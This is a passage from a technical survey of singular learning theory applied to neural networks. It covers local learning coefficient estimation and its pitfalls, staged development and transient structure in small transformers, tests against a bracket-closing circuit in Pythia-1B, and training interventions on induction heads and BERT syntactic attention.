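6. Throw away the early steps, before the wandering has spread out, and average the remaining losses. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

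The choice of γ affects the answer. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the samples should cover the volume of the minimum without reaching its neighbours. We can work out the effect exactly when the loss rises as μu²/2 in some direction u. That direction should count as ½, but it contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature μ = 1 contributes 0.46, and one with μ = 0.01 contributes 0.05. The estimate therefore counts the steep directions almost in full and the shallow ones very little. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localised estimate approaches the true λ under suitable conditions on γ, and their estimates came close to known values in deep linear networks. Keeping the samples in a sensible region is harder in larger language models.

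The definition also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the loss with a measure of how far a network's predictions move from the checkpoint's own, which makes the checkpoint a minimum by construction. But the resulting number measures how tightly the weights fix the network's present behaviour, which may differ from how tightly the data fix that behaviour.

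### Between the weights and their history

The LLC at w* depends on the weights, the architecture (which determines what nearby weights would do) and the data distribution, but not on the path training took. Two runs that end at the same weights therefore have the same LLC, even if they started from different weights or saw the examples in a different order.

The learning coefficient λ can change with the data while the weights stay the same. The network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (1, 1) fits the training example (1, 1) → 2 perfectly, and λ is ½. If we add the example (1, 0) → 1, which the network also fits, the weights (1, 1) become the only ones with zero loss, and λ rises to 1. Someone with only the weights could compute the network's output for every input, but couldn't tell whether fitting the training data required both weights to be 1 or only required them to sum to 2.

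This suggests a third position in the dispute about weights and training, which is to study a neighbourhood of the finished weights together with the data. Wang and Murfet rely on the hypothesis, which Murfet and a co-author call structural Bayesianism, that a network's internal structure is reflected in the posterior around its weights. If some weight changes have no effect and others cancel each other out, the pattern of these changes may show how the parts of the algorithm fit together.

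The position accepts most of the argument from determination. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can also compute what neighbouring weights would do, and needs the data only to know which inputs to compare them on. The data are part of the training history in a loose sense, but they do not include the seeds, the starting weights or the order of events. So the theory does not directly support the claim by Saphra and her colleagues that understanding a network requires knowing its trajectory. It does offer a possible answer to the origin question, by explaining why a learner would arrive at one solution rather than another, but that explanation depends on how closely training resembles Bayesian learning.

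### Developmental interpretability

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and others proposed a research programme called developmental interpretability. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps through which it forms. They acknowledged that Saphra had proposed much the same approach, and added SLT to find and classify the steps in a network's training. One of their two main examples was the abrupt formation of induction heads.

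Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation appears in phase transitions to organise interpretability around them. If so, researchers could detect each transition during training, work out what structure it produced, and piece together an account of the finished network from the sequence. For AI safety, they hoped this would show inspectors when and where to look, and perhaps let them stop a dangerous capability from forming.

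The proposal has an acknowledged gap. Phase transitions in SLT occur as the number of samples grows and concern a whole distribution over weights, whereas a training run is a single point moving through weight space. Physicists do not speak of phase transitions in the motion of one particle. Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are nonetheless transitions in the SLT sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training.

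Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, called the programme one of the most interesting in her field, but doubted that phase transitions should be its central subject. She would focus on generalisation instead, since any method of making AI safe has to keep working outside its training data. Another reader thought the proposal had undersold phase transitions, because observers can see where a network's behaviour is heading while it changes gradually, and most need warning of sudden changes.

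Two years later Hoogland wrote that people had begun to use "developmental interpretability" for any study of a network's internals at several checkpoints. He prefers to call that interpretability over time, which is older than his programme and doesn't need SLT. The tracking of dictionary features by Stecher and colleagues would be an example. He reserves "developmental interpretability" for a method in which researchers replace the training process, which is easy to run but hard to describe, with an idealised Bayesian process, for which the reverse is true. They use SLT to derive predictions and measuring tools for the ideal process, then apply these to the real one. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that they connect the two by treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as one of the solutions between which a Bayesian learner would choose.

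Hoogland also gave a practical reason for the early focus on training. The LLC of a finished network is a single number, but measuring it at checkpoints throughout training gives a curve, so researchers could learn much more from a coarse tool. With finer tools, they don't always need checkpoints. In his account, then, studying training was valuable partly because the tools for studying the final weights were limited. By 2025, in a talk called *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he was presenting the theory as a basis for both interpreting networks after training and choosing data to align them.

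### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

The free-energy argument concerns a learner that considers all possible weight settings at once. No one can do this for a large network, and gradient descent instead follows a single path. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a central open question is whether the geometry of SLT also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Kosoy regards the missing connection to gradient descent as one of two main gaps in the theory, and suggests replacing ideal Bayesian inference with a procedure that a computer could run.

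Gradient flow and Bayesian learning can give different results. When the network a·b·x learns to multiply by 6 from clean data, the starting weights determine whether gradient flow ends at (a, b) = (2, 3) or (1, 6). The Bayesian posterior spreads along the whole curve ab = 6 in proportion to the prior and does not depend on the starting weights.

Random noise makes gradient descent more like sampling from a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which gradient descent on random batches approximately samples from a flattened posterior: the steps are small, each batch is a tiny part of the data, and the noise in the gradients varies slowly as the weights change. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the noise disappears and the method becomes ordinary descent to a minimum. The condition on the noise also fails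 in the example with clean data, because the gradients on every batch shrink to zero as the network approaches the curve.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that Langevin dynamics, in which the noise never dies away, drifts from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and that the pull becomes very strong close to them. According to the paper, there was little reason in advance to expect such methods to favour singular solutions. The result covers analytic losses and small step sizes. ReLU networks would need a separate theory because their losses have kinks.

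Researchers who use SLT mostly treat the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as something to test. Murfet says that the step from the first to the second has no rigorous justification, but that one can assume the two are similar, make a prediction and see whether it holds. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. They used the posterior to derive changes to the data, and these changes had the predicted effects on ordinary training, which they count as evidence for the hypothesis.

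Joar Skalse criticises the theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), but he doesn't share this objection. He says that gradient descent is in practice quite similar to Bayesian sampling. A commenter on the post thought the difference mattered more than many people realise, and pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though a better solution exists. Someone replied that the posterior also gives the memorising solution some probability, so it is more useful to compare how often networks memorise with how often the posterior predicts they will.

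The objection affects some uses of SLT more than others. The LLC at a given w* is a geometric property of the loss, whatever process produced w*. But the explanation of why training moves from A to B, and why it does so suddenly, depends on the resemblance holding.

### How much data is enough

Even for a perfect Bayesian learner, the free-energy formula is exact only as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data, the formula's errors may be very large for networks with many weights. It also notes that the formula assumes exact singularities, whereas a real network may have directions that are only almost free.

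A small change to one of the two-weight losses shows the problem. Let the loss be

(w₁ + w₂)² + 0.0001·(w₁ − w₂)²

Strictly, this is a regular model with λ = 1, since the loss rises in every direction. But the second term never exceeds 0.0004 between −1 and 1. At a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the region is still a strip, and its area shrinks like ε^½. It becomes an ellipse, whose area shrinks like ε, only when ε is well below 0.0004. A learner with n samples is sensitive to loss differences of about 1/n, so the model behaves as if λ were about ½ at a thousand samples and 1 at a million.

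This matters more for any argument that uses an exact λ from the theory to predict what a network will do than for the estimator, which works at a finite n anyway and would give something near the value that applies at that scale. An SLT researcher who took part in the debate with Skalse said the formula had done surprisingly well with modest amounts of data in small models, and that whether it does so in large language models remains open.

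### One number for many computations

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how constrained a solution is, but not what it computes. Ji and colleagues note that SLT's measurements cannot by themselves identify the computation behind a change in the loss geometry. If a network lost one mechanism and gained another at the same step, the LLC might barely change.

By design, the LLC is also the same for some networks with different weights. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged as long as it preserves the loss. They count this as an advantage, because merely rescaling a ReLU network changes many older measures of flatness. Halving a and doubling b is one such change of coordinates, so the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) have the same LLC. But these networks respond differently to the next training step and to random errors in their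 weights. Replacing the two weights with their LLC would therefore discard information needed to predict the effects of further training.

Researchers have responded by measuring more quantities. They can vary one attention head while holding the rest of the network fixed, which gives an LLC for that head. Wang and Murfet also use *susceptibilities*, which measure how a quantity like this changes when one kind of text becomes slightly more common in the data. Measuring these for many heads and many kinds of text gives a large table, whose patterns can link particular heads to particular regularities in the text. Researchers still have to interpret the patterns, often by comparing them with circuits others have found by ablation.

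Ji and colleagues also ask what the theory adds. Near a trained network, any estimate of this kind is a function of the Fisher information, an ordinary measure of curvature, plus corrections. If the corrections are small, much simpler tools would give nearly the same numbers. They argue that researchers can find out only by computing both the estimate and the simpler measures on the same samples.

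### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Skalse's main criticism is of a larger claim, that SLT explains why neural networks do well on new data. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet training tends to find one that works. Skalse disputes one step in an argument for how SLT explains this, that a low λ means a simple function. The other steps are that Bayesian learning favours a low λ and that simple functions generalise. Whether a low λ goes with a simple function depends on how the model turns weights into functions, and the theory's general theorems don't settle this.

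His example was a model that learns polynomials up to degree four. One weight gives the constant term, a product of two weights gives the coefficient of x, a product of three gives that of x², and so on. He argued that this model would be biased towards complicated polynomials. A respondent was unsure that the coefficients would produce this bias, and the rule for products of powers supports the doubt. If the inputs cover a range of values, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ whether it is zero or not, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial.

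Lau and colleagues built an example that does make Skalse's point. It has one weight, between 0 and 1:

f(x; w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as copying the input, and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the loss is roughly quadratic, so λ = ½ for the simple function. Near w = 0 the output changes only in proportion to w⁸, so the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16 for the lookup table. The lower λ biases this model towards the lookup table.

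They reply that the LLC is meant to measure how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, not how complex it is in general. They also find the example contrived, because a real network's weights seem to act more like a program's source code than like a dial that selects between two ready-made answers. In the two-neuron tanh network, for instance, the function that needs only one neuron does leave more weights free. Lau and colleagues think a low LLC may well go with simplicity in neural networks generally, but nobody has proved it.

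Murfet helped narrow the disagreement by separating two puzzles. The first is how a model with far too many weights can generalise well. He thinks SLT comes close to solving this, apart from questions about gradient descent, finite data and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the kinds of data people care about, and he agreed that the theory is far from answering this. Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also conceded that some popular writing about SLT had let readers believe the theory had solved both puzzles. He said he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge from them, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

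Kosoy's other main reservation is close to Skalse's. SLT covers every singular model, so it cannot yet explain what is special about the architectures that work. Skalse would look for the answer in the map from weights to functions, where he believes a simple function has exponentially more weight settings than a complex one. Kosoy suggests that successful architectures may share some universal property, or that their learning coefficients may match an independently justified notion of simplicity. She wrote that SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if someone filled both of the gaps she describes.

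## Measuring the local learning coefficient during training

Several research groups have estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. In models with up to a few million weights, these estimates have revealed changes that were not visible in the loss. There is good reason to doubt that the usual estimator measures the LLC at all in models with a billion weights or more.

### Stages in two small transformers

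In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC during the training of two models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, the design Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction heads. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression, in which the model must work out a new linear rule from the examples in each prompt.

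The researchers divided each run into stages using only the LLC. They smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary at every plateau, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling. They based this on the free-energy argument, in which a Bayesian learner stays at one solution for a while and then moves quickly to another. Each model had five stages. They then searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with these stages.

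| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
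| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best answer that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

Late in training, the regression model got worse on large inputs. This is the clearest case of a change that the loss did not reveal, because the model kept improving on ordinary prompts. But the LLC fell strikingly, and over the same period many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activity before the output, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these zeros explain part of the fall, since the output no longer depended on many of the other weights. Someone with only the last checkpoint could find both the weakness and the zeros, but not that the model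 had once handled large inputs better.

In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions between steps 900 and 6,500. Neither the outputs nor the attention patterns showed this yet. The researchers knew which heads to watch because later checkpoints contained the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues likewise needed the final network to know which frequencies to track.

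LLC stages match other changes less closely than the table suggests. Previous-token heads strengthened throughout the third and fourth stages of the language model, and the regression model's decline on large inputs continued across a stage boundary. The researchers also looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, which made them more likely to find a match than if they had predicted one. However, training runs with other seeds gave similar boundaries, and ordinary curvature measures did not show such clear boundaries in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues say only that the stages roughly coincide with the changes, and leave establishing a causal link to future work.

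The LLC also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model. Nobody has a full theoretical account of stages in which the LLC falls. In the standard example of a Bayesian phase transition, a learner moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC, and saddle-to-saddle dynamics also lead to increasingly complex solutions. A learner could instead reduce its free energy by lowering the LLC while the loss stayed the same.

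Compared with the progress measures for modular addition, the LLC has one practical advantage. Researchers can compute it without knowing what mechanism is forming.

### One head and one kind of text

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore let the sampler move only one attention head's weights. In some measurements, they also computed the loss on a different kind of text from the training data. They call the results refined LLCs.

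The LLCs of a network's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. With the loss (w₁ + w₂)², the LLC of both weights together is ½. Each weight alone also has an LLC of ½, because when one is fixed, it can no longer compensate for a change in the other.

Wang and colleagues used the same language-model design and first sorted its heads into types without using the LLC. Some heads attended mainly to the previous token, some to the current token, and some were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads because ablating them usually damaged the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps. When they then used an algorithm to cluster the heads by their LLC curves alone, the clusters matched these types.

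The final value of each curve already contained much of this information. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with low values, and heads that had memorised many multigrams ended with high ones. Heads of the same type also had curves of similar shape, with turning points at similar times. How much the shape adds depends on how well the final values alone would sort the heads.

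The researchers correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher LLCs on computer code, which is full of repetition, and that heads specialised in multigrams rare in code would have lower ones. At the end of training, the two induction heads in the second layer had nearly identical LLCs on the training data, but one had a significantly higher LLC on code. When the researchers ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters more often than when they ablated the other. All of this can be done on the last checkpoint. The new information came from changing the data, which fits the position that one should study the neighbourhood of the finished weights together with the data. The LLC curves over training also showed that in-context learning developed at different times in the two heads.

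Training history played a larger part in the discovery of a previously unknown circuit. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams, but complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues reasoned that this cooperation would probably begin when previous-token heads formed, because that is when a two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They also thought it might displace some of what the heads had stored about simple multigrams. To check, they had a one-layer transformer generate text and compared each head's LLC on that text with its LLC on the real training data. The two sets of values were similar early in training, as expected. The comparisons led the researchers to a multigram circuit, and they found further evidence for it with other interpretability methods. If the circuit is in the final weights, someone could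 in principle have found it there by ablation, but the LLC curves suggested where in the model and when in training to look.

### Solutions that a network abandons

The fading of in-context learning raised the question of why a network would develop a structure and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, where they trained transformers on regression prompts with an intermediate variety of linear rules. At first the transformers behaved like ridge regression, a general method that estimates the rule from the examples while shrinking the coefficients towards zero. Later they specialised in the rules used in training.

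Suppose the training rules are y = x and y = 3x, with noise of variance 0.1, and a prompt contains the single example (1, 2.2). Ridge regression, set up for slopes with mean 0 and variance 1, estimates a slope of 2.2/1.1 = 2. A specialised predictor, limited to the two training rules, gives the second about 55 times the probability of the first and estimates a slope of 2.96. The specialised predictor does better if the prompt comes from one of the training rules, but ridge regression does better if it comes from a new rule such as y = 2x.

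In terms of free energy, ridge regression is like solution A in the earlier example, with a higher loss and a lower LLC. The specialised predictor is like solution B, with a lower loss but a higher LLC because it has to encode the particular rules. A Bayesian learner would therefore switch from ridge regression to the specialised predictor as data accumulate. Carroll and colleagues propose that this changing trade-off between loss and complexity explains temporary structures in general, and they report that their LLC measurements support this.

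Testing the finished transformer on new rules would reveal that it had specialised, but could not show that it had once used a general method. The earlier checkpoints show this, and the LLC helps to explain it. That explanation depends on gradient descent behaving like a Bayesian learner during training. Specialisation also does not always raise the LLC. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, where the rules came from a continuous distribution and there was no list to memorise, the LLC fell as the model specialised.

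Grokking seems to run in the opposite direction, from a complex solution to a simple one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes it as a move between two regions of weight space with almost no training loss, from one where the network has memorised its examples to one where it has learned the rule. If the second region has the lower LLC, a Bayesian learner would prefer it. The paper separates this preference from the timing of the move under gradient descent, which the theory does not predict. The amount of data stays the same throughout training, so this is not a phase transition caused by a growing sample.

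The researchers trained networks on modular addition, each with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. They averaged the LLC over 100 runs with different seeds and a modulus of 53, estimating it from the training pairs alone. The average rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed sharply and accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. The total curvature of the loss followed the LLC until the networks had generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature rose. The researchers suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the networks but also making the loss steeper in the directions that mattered.

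They also derived formulas for the LLC, but these support the account less well than the curves do. With modulus p and K hidden neurons, the value for memorisation lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and the value for the learned rule is ½K(3p − 1). For p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the 100 runs, memorisation gives at most 27,136 and the rule gives 80,896, although the account predicts a lower value for the rule. The two numbers are not really comparable, because the first applies when only the output weights can vary, and the second is a reference value that falls if the network effectively uses fewer neurons. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 for the value to fall below 27,136. The evidence that the LLC drops when a network groks therefore comes from measuring it at successive checkpoints, since the last value alone would not have shown a drop.

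The final LLC values grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned to add. Spare neurons would leave the LLC unchanged, so a wide network is not simply a narrow one with spare neurons.

### Compression in larger language models

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so researchers have to check their estimates indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression to do this. They rounded every weight of a model to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. The more values a model needs, the harder it is to compress.

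Their argument connects this number to the LLC through volume. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h puts each setting in a cell of volume h^d. If the cell may be no larger than the region whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then h^d is about ε^λ, and the number of bits needed for each weight is roughly

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 1/1,024, a regular model, with λ = d/2, needs 5 bits per weight. A model with λ = 0.4d needs 4.

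A cell may have the right volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region because of its shape. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)² and a tolerance of 0.01, the low-loss strip has an area of 0.39, the same as a square with sides of 0.62. But a square centred on the minimum fits inside the strip only if its sides are at most 0.1. The researchers present the volume condition as a stand-in for the real requirement, so the relation had to be tested by experiment.

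They measured both quantities at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 in the models they highlight, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. A more important problem is that in each of these models, the estimated LLC rose throughout training while the model became harder to compress. Any two quantities that increase during training will correlate, even if they are otherwise largely unrelated, though their relationship need not be nearly linear. Urdshals and colleagues regard the result as an independent check on LLC estimates for large models. The main limitations they name are that the estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

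### Testing the geometry against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by testing whether measurements of the loss geometry agree with ablation. The two should agree because changing the weights of a part of a network should do more damage if that part matters more to a computation. The researchers used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers.

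The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket must be ")". At the end of training, Pythia-1B's most probable next token was the correct closing bracket in 59.5% of the scored positions, but most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. When the researchers considered only the four kinds of closing bracket, the correct one was the most probable 86% of the time.

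They first identified a circuit without using any geometry. It has 26 components in five stages, which encode each token, keep track of the open brackets, identify which type must close next, select the matching bracket and shape the final prediction. To check it, they removed the directions in which the circuit records the open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they instead removed random sets with the same number of directions, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%.

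They then changed the weights of one component at a time, by amounts small enough to preserve the model's predictions, and computed three quantities:

- The **Fisher trace** measures how quickly the predictions change, on average, when the component's weights move in a random direction.
- The **count of constrained directions** is the quadratic part of the LLC estimate when the sampler gives the loss much more weight than the pull back to the starting point. Each steep direction contributes about ½.
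- The **gain Fisher** measures how quickly the predictions change when the component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker.

The table shows how closely changes in each quantity from one checkpoint to the next followed changes in the effect of ablation. Each number is the median rank correlation over the 144 components, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of changes, ranked by size, were in exactly the same order.

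| Quantity | Compared with the component's own ablation effect | Compared with the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace correlated barely more strongly with its own effect than with the median effect across the model, so most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that all components share. A smaller part is specific to each component, because for 82% of components the trace correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's effect.

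The other two rows need qualification. The count of constrained directions is more specific, but its correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components of the circuit, whose roles the researchers knew, against 0.47 for the rest. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 components gained influence by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count. The gain Fisher's high score is less impressive than it looks, because it measures the effect of slightly weakening a component's output, which is a mild form of ablation.

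A component's geometry can also change because of changes elsewhere in the network. The Fisher trace fell during most of training and rose again late. The researchers traced the late rise by building hybrid models that combined weights from different checkpoints. It came almost entirely from changes in earlier layers, which altered the component's input. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace. Likewise, the LLC curve for any single head may change even if that head's weights stay fixed.

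LLC estimates from the last checkpoint alone ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. But on brackets in natural text, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The estimates evidently also depended on how the researchers scaled the weight changes, which does not affect the true LLC. When they moved every weight by a similar absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical size of weights in its matrix, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

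The results also suggest that the theory adds little to ordinary curvature while the weights stay close enough to preserve the predictions. Within that range, curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and at one of the more sensitive settings the next correction was typically 0.03% of the total. The number of constrained directions kept growing with sensitivity, about fourfold for each of two successive tenfold increases and faster after that, because the directions range from steep to shallow with no gap between them. A single LLC reported for such a component is therefore its value at a particular scale. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other computations may behave differently.

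### How far the sampler moves the weights

The usual estimator is supposed to explore weights near w*. Ji and colleagues measured how far it moves from w* in Pythia-1B, using the standard settings of a public software library. After 160 steps, it had typically moved the weights by about three times their size with a small step size, and by about seven times with a larger one. None of the 48 runs ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions.

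The noise causes most of this. It has variance δ at each step, so it moves each weight by about √(δs) in s steps. With δ = 0.00001 and 160 steps, that is 0.04, several times the size of a typical weight in this model. The standard pull towards the starting point, γ = 100, is too weak to prevent this, because even in a very long run it would only hold each weight to within about 1/√γ, or 0.1, of that point.

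A pull strong enough to keep the weights within 5% of their typical size would need a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the slope of the loss has almost no influence on where the sampler goes, so the samples reflect the pull and contain little information about the shape of the low-loss region. Ji and colleagues conclude that adjusting the settings cannot solve this problem and that researchers have to exclude distant samples explicitly.

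With the smaller step size, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, although a true LLC cannot be. The sampler had moved to weights with lower loss on the small set of examples used for the estimate, so the average loss along its path was lower than the loss at the start.

Other settings can produce a plausible curve for the wrong reason. In an earlier sweep of the whole model, the researchers had used a much weaker pull and given the loss much less weight. At the last checkpoint, the loss was 1.38 nats before sampling and averaged 10.56 during it. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled weights had lost nearly everything the model had learned. The estimate grows with the gap between the loss during sampling and the checkpoint's loss. If the loss during sampling is always close to the level of random guessing, the estimate rises whenever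 the checkpoint's loss falls, and the LLC curve is little more than the loss curve upside down. Across the 154 checkpoints, the estimate's correlation with the negative of the loss was about 0.99. The two matched less closely after step 2,000, so the inverted loss does not explain the whole LLC curve.

This could explain why estimated LLCs rise during the training of large models, but it does not show that the estimates of Urdshals and colleagues are wrong. They used a different sampler, which adapts its step size to each weight, and Ji and colleagues did not repeat their measurements. Researchers could settle this by recording how far that sampler moves the weights and how much the loss rises, and then checking whether the relation with compression still holds when the samples stay close to the checkpoint.

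Researchers who use these estimates have mostly defended their ranking, not their exact values. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that an LLC estimate for a transformer is accurate, but have reason to believe that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true LLC is higher too. Ji and colleagues found that discarding the sampler's early steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of components. This shows that the ranking changed little under one change of procedure, not that it matches the ranking of the true values. The distant samples also carried some information, since they tracked how well a probe could read off the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the strictly local measurements did.

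The small transformers are less exposed to these problems. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training once the pull was strong enough. Their regression model also provides evidence against the simplest artefact, that the estimated LLC is just the loss curve upside down. The estimate fell while the model improved on ordinary prompts, whereas an upside-down loss curve would have kept rising.

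## Experiments that alter the training run

Measurements at successive checkpoints can show that two changes in a network happened together, but not that one caused the other. To test for causation, researchers change the training run and see what the network then learns.

Ablation is done after training, so it shows only what a network depends on now. If removing an attention head breaks a language model's grammar, the model might still have learned grammar equally well had that head never formed. Or the model may no longer need the head, even though it could not have learned grammar without it. To find out whether the head was needed for learning, an experimenter has to stop it from forming and train the model again.

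### How induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. No change in the training settings was scheduled for that period.

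The change also appeared in predictions of single words. The name "Dursleys" occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and during the window a model became much better at predicting the name's last token. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Both changes would be expected in a model that had begun to copy from earlier text.

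Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the coincidence might have another cause. The models may have learned at that moment to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. For the large models, the researchers also had only 15 checkpoints, so the timing was weaker evidence.

They therefore changed the architecture. Each position in a text has a key, a list of numbers, and a head attends to positions whose keys match what it is looking for. For an induction head to find C in "A B C A B", the key at C must contain information about B. A previous-token head in an earlier layer normally supplies it, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form an induction head. Olsson and colleagues let every head blend neighbouring keys:

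new key at position j = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that training adjusts separately for each head, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key at C is 20% C's own key and 80% B's, and one layer is enough.

With this "smeared key", one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual. Since the one-layer models had no other attention layer to combine with, their result counts against the explanation that the models had learned to combine layers in general. It doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, where other mechanisms might also benefit from easy access to the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

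The experiment addresses the origin question by showing that limited access to the previous token was holding the ability back. Ablating heads in one finished model could not have shown this. But the idea for the experiment came from finished models, since researchers had already worked out what an induction head needs by studying small two-layer transformers. The one-layer result also didn't require checkpoints, only a comparison of models trained with and without the change.

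In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) altered training more finely by clamping chosen activations, which means controlling their values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. If induction heads form sooner when clamping supplies one part of the computation, then slow learning of that part was delaying them. Using this method, they identified three subcircuits that interact to form induction heads and produce the sudden change. These subcircuits also help explain why the timing of the change depends on the data.

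### Suppressing attention to syntax

BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads attend from a word to grammatically linked words, such as from a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found that pruning these heads from a trained model did more damage than pruning others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model needs this syntactic attention to learn grammar.

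In ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention jumped at the beginning of this fall. Soon afterwards the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly different ungrammatical one. To find out whether the earlier jump was necessary for the later one, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

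L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the usual loss for filling in words, and γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. The sum covers all such pairs. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results averaged over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
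| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

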